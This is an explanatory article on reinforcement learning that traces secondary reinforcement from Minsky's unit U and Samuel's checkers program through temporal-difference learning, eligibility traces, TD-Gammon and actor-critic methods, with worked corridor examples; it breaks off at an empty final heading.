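# Secondary reinforcement and learned value predictions as a reward landscape for hill-climbing agents

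## Hill climbing, rare rewards and secondary reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that grade what happened, without examples of what it should have done instead. Most such programs make small adjustments and keep those that raise the score. This works poorly when reward is rare. If a maze-running robot is rewarded only at the exit, nearly all of its early attempts earn nothing, so it has no basis for preferring one to another. One remedy, which dates from the 1950s, is for the program to learn which situations tend to come before reward and to treat reaching them as a partial reward. This is called secondary reinforcement, a term from animal psychology. In current systems, a component called the critic provides this partial reward by learning to predict future reward.

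### States, rewards and values

At each moment, the learner, or agent, faces a situation called its state. It takes an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and assigns each state either one fixed action or a probability for each action. The primary reward is the reward the task itself provides, as opposed to anything learned or added later.

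In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five states, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in state 1 and can step left or right, but a step left from state 1 leaves it where it was. A step right from state 5 takes it out of the corridor, ends the episode (one run from start to finish) and gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

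G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight out from state 1 receives four rewards of 0 and then a reward of 1, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Every detour lowers the return. With γ = 1, an agent that wandered for a thousand steps before leaving would get the same return as one that left at once.

The value of a state under a given policy is the return the agent can expect if it follows that policy from that state. For the policy "always step right", the values of states 1 to 5 are 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For "always step left", they are all zero. The value function, V, gives the value of each state, and V* is the value function for the best possible policy. Here the best policy is "always step right", so V* is the rising series. Only one step in the corridor gives a reward, yet V* increases at every step towards the exit. However, the task provides only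 rewards, so the agent has to estimate values from experience.

### Hill climbing and its two failures

Hill climbing is one of the simplest ways to improve something. It tries a small change, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats until no small change helps. In *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, the computer scientist Andrew Barto describes the method using a set F of feasible points, one for each candidate solution; an objective function f, which assigns each point a number measuring its goodness; and a neighbourhood function N, where N(x) is the set of points reachable from x by a simple change. The procedure starts somewhere in F, moves to a neighbour y with f(y) > f(x), and stops when no such neighbour exists. If the points form a continuous space and f is smooth, each step can follow the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, so that x becomes x + η∇f(x), where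 η sets the size of the step. Steps overshoot the peak if η is too large and make very slow progress if it is too small.

Hill climbing needs only local information and no record of past steps. Marvin Minsky noted another advantage in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 survey of the field, which is that the sampling needed to find the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

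Hill climbing can stop at a local maximum, a point that no small change improves although better points exist elsewhere. It can also get stuck on a plateau, where small changes don't affect the score and so give no direction to follow. (Barto's formal definition of a local maximum, any point at least as good as all its neighbours, also includes points in the middle of a plateau, but the term ordinarily means a peak with lower ground around it.) Barto thinks plateaus are probably the more serious problem, since hill climbing "needs a hill to climb", though people worry more about local maxima. His example is a search through all cooking instructions of a fixed length, scored by taste. Almost no small change to a random list makes it produce anything edible. Minsky had made the same judgement, and used the name "Mesa Phenomenon" for the pattern where a small change on a hard problem usually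 alters performance either not at all or by a great deal.

A reward that comes only at the goal produces this shape. Suppose the corridor agent's policy fixes one action for each state. Of the 2⁵ = 32 such policies, only "always right" leaves the corridor. Under any other, the agent turns back at the first state marked "left" and never earns a reward. If a small change means switching the action in one state, 26 of the 31 unrewarded policies have no better neighbour, and a hill climber that starts at one of them stops at once. In a corridor of twenty states, a hill climber would get stuck without reward at all but 21 of the 1,048,576 policies.

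Making the policy random only partly solves this problem. Suppose the agent steps right with the same probability p in every state, and an episode ends after five steps. The chance of reward is then p⁵, which rises smoothly with p, but the agent can only estimate it by running episodes. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the chance of reward from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. An agent that tries each setting for a hundred episodes will see no reward under either about 97% of the time, so it has no practical way to measure the slope.

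Even when the reward arrives, it comes late and all at once. A game of chess may involve a million internal decisions, and the result does not show which of them led to the win. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem. He quoted Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, who found it "extremely doubtful" that a win, loss or draw gave a program enough information to learn in any reasonable time.

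### Two landscapes

A reinforcement learner may climb either of two landscapes. In the value landscape, each point is a state of the task, and its height is that state's predicted value. In the policy landscape, each point is a setting of the policy's parameters, and its height is the expected return.

Barto gives an example of each. The connection weights of an artificial neural network are parameters, and most learning rules for such networks climb (or descend) in the space of weights. The bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* instead climbs by changing its position in the water, while its way of choosing moves stays the same. It travels in a straight line, then stops, tumbles and sets off in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of certain attractive chemicals is rising. Its uphill runs therefore last longer than its downhill ones, and it drifts towards a peak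 of concentration without inspecting neighbouring spots before moving to them.

In the corridor, an agent that already had V* could get out the way the bacterium climbs, by always stepping to the neighbouring state with the higher value. An agent that adjusts p is climbing the policy landscape instead. A local maximum in one landscape need not be matched by one in the other, so saying that a learner is stuck in a local maximum is not very informative unless we specify the landscape. Suppose the agent's estimates for states 1 to 5 are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. An agent that steps only to higher states gets stuck in state 2, a local maximum of its predictions, while the policy landscape still rises steadily towards p = 1. Now suppose instead that a step left from state 1 ends the episode with a reward of 0.2, and that there is no five-step limit. V* still rises all the way from state 1 to state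 5. But an agent with p = 0 leaves at once with 0.2, and a slightly larger p mostly delays that small reward and hardly ever reaches the big one. So p = 0 is a local maximum of the policy landscape, although p = 1 would bring 0.656.

### Secondary reinforcement and Minsky's unit U

Barto lists several ways to deal with plateaus. One is to choose a representation in which good alternatives lie closer together. Another is to use a different search method to find a region with slopes. The last is to change the objective function itself, based on experience, until its values distinguish better alternatives from worse ones. He notes that this approach is most developed in reinforcement learning, in what he calls adaptive critic methods.

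The idea behind such methods comes from psychology. A reinforcer is an event that makes the behaviour just before it more likely to recur. Food is a primary reinforcer for a hungry animal because the animal doesn't have to learn its value. A tone that has regularly come just before food can become a secondary reinforcer because it predicts the food. The animal may then learn a new response that produces only the tone, though how strong this effect is in real animals is a matter for experiment. In the corridor, state 5 comes just before the reward, so arriving in state 5 can come to reinforce the step right from state 4. State 4 then regularly precedes a reinforcing event too, and the process can continue back to the start.

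Minsky turned this into a design for a machine. He started with a simpler system in which a Trainer, either a person or a device, watches the machine and signals each success or failure. If the machine turns right with probability p, a reward after a right turn replaces p with θp + (1 − θ), where θ is a number between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.9, a single reward raises p from 0.5 to 0.55. The Trainer only has to recognise success and doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. But if it recognises only the finished solution, the machine is left on a mesa, where small changes in its behaviour usually make no difference to the reward.

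So Minsky added a unit, U, and routed the Trainer's signals through it. U also receives stimuli from the environment and learns which ones are followed by reinforcement. When one of those stimuli recurs, U sends the machine the reinforcement signal that used to follow it, whether or not the Trainer has sent anything. The machine thus gets partial reinforcement before it solves the whole problem, for instance when it solves a relevant subproblem. U learns by association, as Pavlov's dogs did, and does not try out actions. Later systems keep this split between a part that predicts and a part that acts, now called the critic and the actor.

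As described so far, U would help with only the last stretch of the corridor, because only state 5 directly precedes the Trainer's signal. Minsky therefore considered letting U's own signals count as reinforcement from which U could learn further associations. This chaining might let the machine handle long sequences of subproblems. He thought the scheme "quite powerful, in principle". If the early training had been realistic, the machine could eventually do without the Trainer.

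Minsky gave two warnings. The first was that chaining creates a loop, because U's output feeds back into U's own learning, and something has to stabilise it. He did not specify U's learning rule, so the severity of the problem depends on details he left open, but a badly chosen rule can make the signals grow without limit. Suppose U adds to each state's signal the full signal of the state that follows, and the agent moves back and forth between states 2 and 3, which both start with a signal of 0.1. State 2 rises to 0.2, then state 3 to 0.3, then state 2 to 0.5, and so on, without any primary reward. (Temporal-difference learning, the standard modern rule, avoids this particular kind of runaway growth by moving each prediction part of the way towards a discounted target instead of adding to it.) Minsky suspected that the difficulty of stabilising the loop might explain why experimenters had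 such trouble demonstrating chaining in lower animals.

The other warning is that an autonomous machine, one that reinforces itself, has less and less to check its judgements against, and its values "may drift to a 'nonadaptive' condition". If the corridor's exit closed and nobody corrected U, the machine would still be reinforced for reaching state 5, even though the reward no longer existed.

### Samuel's checkers program

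A program that learned in roughly this way was already running. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Minsky discussed this work alongside U as a case of learning from expectations, though Samuel had not presented it as secondary reinforcement.

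The program scored a board position with a weighted sum of 16 features, such as mobility, drawn from a list of 38. To choose a move, it looked ahead, usually at least three moves, and scored the positions at the end of each line. It then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Samuel called the resulting score for the current position its backed-up score.

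The program learned by making the plain score agree with the backed-up one. After each move it compared the backed-up score of the current position with the plain score it had saved at its previous move, and the difference was called delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier position had been better than its score, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in that position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. When delta was negative, it did the reverse. It made these changes gradually, using a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta. Samuel trusted the backed-up score because he reasoned that a crude scoring rule matters less the further ahead one looks. In a first series of 28 games, which averaged 68 moves, about 20 moves per game led to a change in the scoring sum, whereas the result alone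 would have provided feedback only once per game.

The scoring sum had no term for a win. Samuel instead tied learning to winning by fixing the weight of one feature, the advantage in pieces. With the sign of that weight reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. Samuel saw that he needed a fixed term because a program that only makes its scores agree with each other could base them on a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then be perfectly consistent but useless. He believed that the fixed piece term ruled this out. That seems too strong, since the adjustable features could in principle combine to cancel the term, but it did make the useless solution harder to reach.

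Early versions also compared new scores with old ones computed from weights that had since changed. This made the program oscillate, which Samuel likened to the behaviour of an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. Recomputing the old score after each change in the weights stopped the oscillations. Another version, which simply memorised positions with their backed-up scores, had trouble finishing endings with two kings against one. Every move still led to a win, so the scores gave it no basis for choosing moves that brought the win closer. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move of look-ahead it had passed through, which acts as a discount factor.

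Samuel also encountered local maxima, which he called "secondary maxima". These were in the policy landscape, since the weights determine the moves. The learning player, Alpha, played against Beta, a copy whose weights stayed fixed during a game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had collected enough marks for failing to win, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it off a local maximum.

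The results were good but uneven. In the first series Alpha won 16 games and lost 12, with five of the losses in the last seven games, though wins were a poor measure of its progress because its opponent was by then a recent copy of itself. Human opponents at about this stage described the program as a better-than-average player. Samuel judged the learning surprisingly fast but "quite erratic and none too stable", and traced part of the trouble to credit assignment, because spectacular moves were getting credit that belonged to the quiet moves that had set them up. After he revised the program, it won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in a second series, though he warned that these figures were not strictly comparable with the first. The program came to play the middle game well, but after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that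 this kind of learning worked best when the consequences of a move were not long delayed. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported much stronger play from a new way of scoring positions and deeper look-ahead, but the program still could not outplay the masters.

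## Learning to predict reward with temporal differences

Samuel's checkers program corrected each score as soon as it had computed the next one, without waiting for the game to end. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) turned the idea behind such systems into a general method of prediction, temporal-difference (TD) learning. His example is a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If he gives a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, he can immediately raise his prediction for days like that Monday, while a conventional learner would wait for Saturday's weather. In reinforcement learning, a critic uses the same method to predict return.

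### The update rule

The return from a state is the next reward plus the discounted return from the state that follows. Averaging over everything that can happen under the policy gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = average of [r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. Correct values satisfy this equation in every state, so successive predictions must agree once the reward and the discount are taken into account. A learner's estimates usually don't agree. When the agent steps from s to s′, the size of the disagreement is the TD error, written δ:

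δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means that the step turned out better than V(s) predicted. The simplest TD method, TD(0), removes a fraction α of the disagreement by moving the earlier prediction, where α is the step size:

1. Give every state a starting value, such as 0. The end of an episode always has the value 0.
2. In state s, choose an action with the policy and observe r and s′.
3. Compute δ and add αδ to V(s).
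4. Continue from s′, or start a new episode if this one has ended, and go back to step 2.

The procedure needs no memory of earlier steps. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes it as a combination of two older approaches. Monte Carlo methods learn from raw experience but can't update until the outcome is known, while dynamic programming updates estimates from other estimates but needs a model of the task. Updating one prediction from another is called bootstrapping.

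The reward in the formula also prevents the failure that worried Samuel, in which scores are consistent with each other but meaningless. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, equal values in all states would satisfy the equation only if they were all zero, and they can't all be zero because there is a reward at the exit.

### The corridor, episode by episode

Suppose the agent always steps right, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and all values start at 0. In the first episode nothing changes until the last step, because each earlier step compares one zero with another. On leaving state 5 the agent gets a reward of 1 where it had predicted 0, so δ is 1 and the value of state 5 rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from state 4 leads to a state worth 0.5, and state 4 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. In the third, the last three states change as follows:

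- State 3: 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.225 − 0) = 0.101
- State 4: 0.225 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225) = 0.45
- State 5: 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875

| After episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
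| 20 | 0.652 | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Final values | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value spreads back by one state per episode, which is the chaining that Minsky had in mind for his unit U. This is slow, because in a corridor of a hundred states, state 1 would keep its value of 0 until the hundredth episode. The calculation also assumes that the agent already walks to the exit. TD learning spreads value back from a reward only after the agent has found it, so it doesn't help the agent find the reward the first time.

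### n-step returns and eligibility traces

One way to speed this up is to count several real rewards before relying on a prediction. The n-step return is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where sₙ is the state reached after n steps. With n = 2, the first episode in the corridor raises state 4 to 0.45 as well as state 5 to 0.5. Value then spreads back two states per episode and reaches state 1 in the third.

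A learner can average the n-step returns over all n instead of picking one. The λ-return (lambda-return) gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Computing it directly requires waiting for later rewards, but eligibility traces give nearly the same result during the episode. Each state has a trace, which records how recently the agent was there. At every step the learner multiplies all the traces by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then changes every state's value by αδ times that state's trace.

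With λ = 0.8, the traces of states 5 to 1 are 1, 0.72, 0.518, 0.373 and 0.269 when the agent first leaves the corridor. The single TD error of 1 gives these states values of 0.5, 0.36, 0.259, 0.187 and 0.134, so one episode produces a slope along the whole corridor. This method is called TD(λ). Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), and setting λ = 1 amounts to waiting for the outcome.

### Compared with waiting for the outcome

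A Monte Carlo learner moves V(s) towards the observed return. In the corridor, it learns much faster than TD(0). After three episodes with α = 0.5, every state has reached 87.5% of its final value, and state 1 has a value of 0.574, compared with 0 under TD(0). But the corridor is deterministic, and the argument for TD is based mainly on tasks with random outcomes.

Sutton gives the example of a board-game position that a player knows is bad because it has led to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches a new position, moves from there to the bad one, and wins anyway. A Monte Carlo learner associates the new position with winning, while a TD learner associates it with the bad position. The TD learner's conclusion is better because the win came from luck later in the game.

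Monte Carlo targets have no bias but high variance, while TD targets have less variance but include any error in the next prediction. If a win counts as 1 and there is no discount, the new position is worth 0.1. The Monte Carlo target is the outcome of a single game, either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around that value. A TD learner with a correct value for the bad position would have a target of 0.1 every time. If it wrongly valued the bad position at 0.2, its target would be off by 0.1, about the typical error of an average over nine complete games. TD therefore has the advantage while data are scarce, and its bias shrinks as the later predictions improve.

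Sutton also describes a case where TD fails. Suppose a player usually loses from the bad position but always wins after reaching it from the new one. TD would still mark the new position as bad, because "the bad position" isn't a complete state. What happens next also depends on how the player got there. Agents that see only part of their surroundings often face this problem. They can include some history in the state, or use longer returns, which depend less on the intermediate predictions.

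To measure the difference, Sutton used a random walk over seven states. Each walk began in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it reached an end, and the learner had to predict the chance of ending on the right. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled, TD(0) had the lowest error and λ = 1, the equivalent of Monte Carlo, had the highest. (A later *Erratum* corrected the plotted errors, which lie between about 0.19 and 0.25.) This ranking is surprising because λ = 1 fits the observed outcomes as closely as possible. The predictions from repeated TD(0) carry over better to new walks. Sutton proved that they are the predictions that would be correct if the transition frequencies in the data were the true probabilities.

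When each set was presented only once, the best λ was around 0.3. TD(0) now did slightly worse because it moved information back only one step at a time, but λ = 1 was still the worst.

### What is proved about convergence

For a table with one entry per state, TD(0) converges to the correct values of the policy that the agent follows, because the Bellman equation shrinks errors. If a learner could replace every V(s) with the exact average of r + γV(s′), its largest error would fall to at most γ times its previous size. For n-step returns the factor is γⁿ, and for λ-returns it is γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the λ-return factor is 0.64, compared with 0.9 for one-step returns.

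Real updates use single samples instead of exact averages, so the step sizes matter too. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) gives the standard conditions, which are that the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The first lets the learner move away from any starting values, and the second makes the noise die out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit to a state meets both. A constant step size of 0.5 fails the second and works in the corridor only because there is no noise. The learner must also keep visiting every state.

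For linear approximation, where a prediction is a weighted sum of features, Sutton proved that the expected predictions of TD(0) converge to the correct ones if the step size is small enough and the states' feature vectors are linearly independent. Linear independence means the features can represent any set of values, as a table can. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy analyzed the harder case of fewer features than states. They showed that linear TD still converges if the data come from the policy being evaluated, but the error of its final predictions can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, which is ten times when γ = 0.9.

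Both n-step returns and traces give recent states at least as much credit as earlier ones. To find out whether this matters, Daley and colleagues studied a general update that is a weighted sum of the TD errors following a visit. They proved that it always converges if the weights never increase with time. If the weights do increase, it can diverge even when the values are stored in a table and the agent learns from its own data. Their counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both correct values are 0. At each step the agent switches states with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays, and the learner updates each state with the TD error from one step later. Suppose the values start at 1 and −1. The first state's value is too high and its own TD error is negative, but the error one step later usually belongs to the other state and is positive. With a step size of 1, the average update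 therefore raises the first value to 1.21 and lowers the second to −1.21, and the gap keeps growing.

### Neural networks and runaway values

A table has nothing to offer about a state the agent has never visited. A neural network can predict a value for it because it computes all its predictions from the same weights w. TD learning then changes the weights instead of a table entry:

w ← w + αδ∇V(s)

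The gradient ∇V(s) measures how much V(s) would change with a small change in each weight. If a robot learns that one spot near the exit is valuable, its predictions for similar spots rise too because they share weights, and mistakes spread in the same way. Moving V(s) towards its target may also move the target, because V(s′) depends on the same weights.

An example with a single weight shows how this can go wrong. State A always leads to state B, B ends the episode, and there are no rewards, so both correct values are 0. The approximation predicts w for A and 2w for B. With γ = 0.9, the TD error for the step from A to B is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. If α is 0.1, each update on that step multiplies w by 1.08, so a hundred updates multiply it by about 2,200.

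This divergence needs three conditions, which Sutton and Barto called the deadly triad. Approximation makes the two predictions share a weight, and bootstrapping makes A's target depend on B's prediction. The third condition is off-policy data, whose mix of steps differs from what the policy being evaluated would produce. An agent that followed the path would also train on the step from B to the end of the episode after every visit to B. That update multiplies w by 0.6, so one full episode multiplies it by 0.65 and the error shrinks. But w diverges when the learner trains on the first step without the second, as can happen when it draws on stored episodes from older policies.

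A common remedy is a target network, a temporarily frozen copy of the network that supplies V(s′). DQN, the program that learned to play many Atari games from screen images in 2015, used one. The copy keeps the target from moving with every update, but it does not remove the cause of the divergence. In the example above, a frozen copy with w = 1 gives A a target of 1.8. When w reaches 1.8 and the learner refreshes the copy, the target becomes 3.24. Target networks often work in practice because real networks and data are seldom this badly matched. Matteo Gallici and colleagues proved in 2024 that TD learning with a neural network can converge even on off-policy data if the network is wide enough, normalises its internal signals and keeps its final weights bounded.

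### TD-Gammon

The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table, so Tesauro used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning. The program played against itself, and the only primary reward came at the end of a game. After each roll of the dice, it tried all the legal moves, chose the one leading to the position with the highest predicted value, and trained the network with TD(λ). It was thus climbing its own value landscape while still learning its shape.

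The first version of Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had no expert knowledge of strategy, and after 300,000 training games it played about as well as the best earlier programs. Tesauro then added features designed by experts and a short look-ahead. A later version, trained on 1.5 million games, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

TD-Gammon combined approximation with bootstrapping and had no guarantee of convergence, but it learned from positions that its own play produced, which avoids off-policy learning, the third part of the triad. The game also helped, because the dice push play into a wide variety of positions without deliberate exploration and make the chance of winning change fairly smoothly from one position to the next. Even random play eventually produces a winner, so the program was never without a reward for long. A maze with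 one distant exit offers none of these advantages, so TD-Gammon's success is weak evidence about such tasks.

### Choosing the settings

The discount factor affects the shape of the landscape as well as the speed of learning. In a corridor of a hundred states with γ = 0.9, the correct value of state 1 is about 0.00003, and the slope near the start is so slight that any error in a network would hide it. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.37. With γ = 1, every state from which the agent is sure to get out has a value of 1, so the correct landscape is flat there. A sensible choice of γ is high enough to give a detectable slope at the start but low enough to make shorter routes worth more.

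A larger λ spreads reward to earlier states faster and depends less on intermediate predictions, but it also makes updates noisier. Daley and colleagues compared several weightings on a random walk of 19 states, chosen to shrink errors at about the same rate. Cutting off the λ-return after 10 or 20 steps hurt performance at larger step sizes, while replacing its smooth decay with a stepwise one helped slightly. Crediting states far in the past therefore seems to matter more than the exact shape of the decay.

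A larger step size makes the critic learn faster but makes its estimates noisier. The step size can shrink over time if the policy is fixed, but a critic usually has to follow a policy that keeps improving, and with very small steps its estimates would reflect behaviour the agent has already given up. Similarly, a target network gives stable but outdated targets if the learner refreshes it too rarely. No setting suits every task, so it is worth checking the critic directly.

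### Checking the critic's accuracy

A small TD error shows only that the predictions agree with each other, not that they are accurate. Before any learning, four of the five steps in the corridor have a TD error of zero, although all the values are wrong.

The most direct way to check the critic is to compare its predictions with observed returns. The developer runs new episodes with the current policy, records the prediction at each step, and calculates the discounted return that followed. Single returns are noisy, so it helps to group similar predictions and compare averages. If predictions near 0.8 are followed by returns of 0.5 on average, the critic is overestimating.

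Explained variance sums up the comparison in one number:

1 − (variance of [return − prediction]) / (variance of return)

A score of 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in returns, 0 means that they do no better than a constant, and a negative score means that they do worse. In a noisy task, even a perfect critic scores below 1. The score ignores constant errors, so predictions that are all 0.3 too high can still score 1. It can also be low for a critic that is already useful. In the corridor, the score is −2.5 after three episodes and −2.7 after five, yet after five episodes the values rise at every step towards the exit, which is all that an agent climbing the value landscape needs.

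For this reason it also helps to plot the predictions along successful episodes. Where there is no intermediate reward and no randomness, the curve should rise by a factor of 1/γ per step, or about 11% with γ = 0.9. A curve that stays flat and jumps just before the goal suggests that value has not yet spread back to earlier states. A dip may reflect a real risk that the agent happened to survive, or an error that would turn a hill climber back. If the curves for failed episodes rise just as steadily, the critic may have learned to track elapsed time instead of the agent's progress.

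### When closeness in time misleads

Traces spread credit over recent states whether or not those states mattered. If someone takes an umbrella in the morning and stays dry in the afternoon, the many unrelated events in between get more credit than the umbrella. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) built a task of this kind, in which only the first of 50 actions matters. The final reward is 0.02 if that action was right and −0.02 if it was wrong, and each step before the end gives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12. The sum of the random rewards in an episode has a standard deviation of about 0.7, much larger than the difference of 0.04 that the agent has to learn.

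The method, R-HCA, learns a hindsight model that estimates the probability that the agent took a given action, given a later reward. R-HCA divides this estimate by the probability the policy gave the action at the time, and weights the reward by the ratio. A random reward doesn't depend on the first action, so the ratio is 1 for both choices and the reward is weighted equally for each. The final reward is 0.02 only if the agent chose correctly, so if the policy had given each action a probability of one half, the correct action gets a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 0. On this task R-HCA learned faster than an earlier hindsight method and faster than actor-critic agents with λ set to 0, 0.8 or 1.

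The advantage depends on the task. Ramesh and colleagues also tested a game in which a paddle must catch a falling fruit but locks in place after a set number of steps. With strong random rewards and a lock after four steps, the actor-critic agent failed almost completely while R-HCA did well. With weaker random rewards, the actor-critic agent did best at nearly every lock time. It also did much better in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task that gives frequent feedback on speed and tilt. The researchers suspect that the hindsight model has trouble tracing a reward with so many causes to one action. The model must also keep learning as the policy changes, since the same reward can point to a different action under a different policy. They suggest using hindsight only at the steps where it is likely to help and ordinary TD learning everywhere else, but they have not yet tested this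 combination.

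## Using changes in prediction as the reward signal

An agent that can predict return still needs a way to use its predictions to choose better actions. TD-Gammon could try each legal move and compare the predicted values of the resulting positions, but many agents can't tell where an action leads until they take it. Such an agent can still compare its prediction before the action with the reward and its new prediction afterward. The difference is the TD error, which corrects the critic, which makes the predictions, and can also serve as the reward for the actor, which chooses the actions.

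### The actor-critic loop

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes how the two components work together. In a simple version, the critic keeps a table of predicted values, and the actor keeps a number for each action in each state, called a preference. The higher an action's preference, the more likely the actor is to choose it. Each step of an episode then goes as follows:

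1. In state s, the actor chooses an action a.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
3. The critic computes the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
4. The critic adds αδ to V(s).
5. The actor adds βδ to its preference for a in state s, where β is the actor's own step size.

Actions become more likely when they turn out better than predicted and less likely when they turn out worse. Barto divides δ into the primary reinforcement r and the secondary reinforcement γV(s′) − V(s). Because the secondary reinforcement includes a prediction of all later reward, the actor only has to learn from the signal that immediately follows each action.

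In the corridor, suppose γ is 0.9, both step sizes are 0.5, and all values and preferences start at 0, so the agent first moves at random. Its first exit raises the value of state 5 to 0.5, as before, and now also raises the preference for stepping right from state 5 to 0.5. If the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the preferences, the chance of that step rises from 50% to 62%. In the second episode, the first step from state 4 to state 5 has a TD error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the actor strengthens a step that brought no primary reward. If the agent then steps back to state 4, whose value has just risen to 0.225, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.225 − 0.5, or about −0.30. This negative error acts as a penalty, although the task itself has no penalties.

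At first the critic's predictions are as uninformed as the actor's choices. The critic corrects each prediction using another prediction, but the target also includes a real reward and therefore tends to be more accurate. Barto describes this as "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". The critic usually needs to learn faster than the actor so that its values keep up with the changing policy.

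### The pole-balancing experiment

*Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) applied this design to a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. At every time step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It has to keep the pole from falling and the cart from reaching either end of its track. The controller receives the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, each sorted into a few ranges. The only primary reward is −1 on failure.

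The critic therefore learns to predict failure. A value near 0 means the pole is fairly safe, and a value near −1 means it is about to fall. If a push moves the system from a state valued at −0.5 to one valued at −0.2, the TD error with γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = 0.32, so the actor receives a positive signal for the recovery. An actor without a critic learns only when the pole falls, and its feedback becomes rarer as it improves.

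Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that the 1983 system balanced the pole for over 60,000 time steps within its first 100 trials. They also repeated the comparison in ten runs of 100 trials each. After 100 trials, the actor alone lasted an average of 1,578 steps before failure, while the actor with a critic lasted 131,297, about 83 times as long. Ten runs is a small sample, however, and each trial stopped at 500,000 steps, so a few runs that reached that limit could account for much of the higher average.

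The choice of ranges also helped. Anderson later built a version with neural networks that took continuous measurements, and it needed about 10,000 trials on average to learn to balance the pole for 7,000 steps.

In the replication, a system that made no predictions outperformed the critic. Rosen and colleagues rewarded the actor whenever the system returned to a state it had already visited in the same trial, with a larger reward for a quicker return. This system lasted an average of more than 400,000 steps. The rule suits pole balancing, where success means rocking back and forth indefinitely. In a maze it would reward the agent for walking in circles, and Rosen and colleagues suggest that returning to an earlier state might deserve a penalty in tasks with a goal.

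### Value and change in value

A critic can cause the same trouble if the agent receives the value of each state it reaches instead of the change in value. Suppose the corridor's values are correct, so that state 4 is worth 0.9, and the agent can also wait where it is. If it receives 0.9 for each step it waits in state 4, staying there forever brings a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Walking out brings only 1.9, including the primary reward of 1 for finishing and the learned reward for reaching state 5. In training, this failure would show up as rising learned reward and longer episodes, with no increase in primary reward.

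The secondary part of the TD error, γV(s′) − V(s), does not have this problem. From state 4, the possible payments are:

- waiting: 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09
- stepping left: 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171
- stepping right: 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0

The right step gets zero reward because the value of state 4 is already based on the agent taking it, and the other two actions get negative rewards. An agent that waits loses 0.09 per step. If it waits forever, this adds up to a discounted loss of 0.9, which is the value it gives up by never leaving.

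This works because successive changes cancel. If the critic stays fixed, the discounted sum of the changes along a path of n steps is

γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

The agent can't increase this sum by going round in circles, since only the first and last states and the number of steps matter. When an episode ends, the final value is 0, so the discounted sum of all the TD errors is the return minus V(s₀). The starting prediction is the same whatever the agent does next, so maximising this sum is the same as maximising the return. (The shaping theorem, which concerns rewards that a designer adds to a task, rests on the same cancellation.)

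### A signal that averages zero

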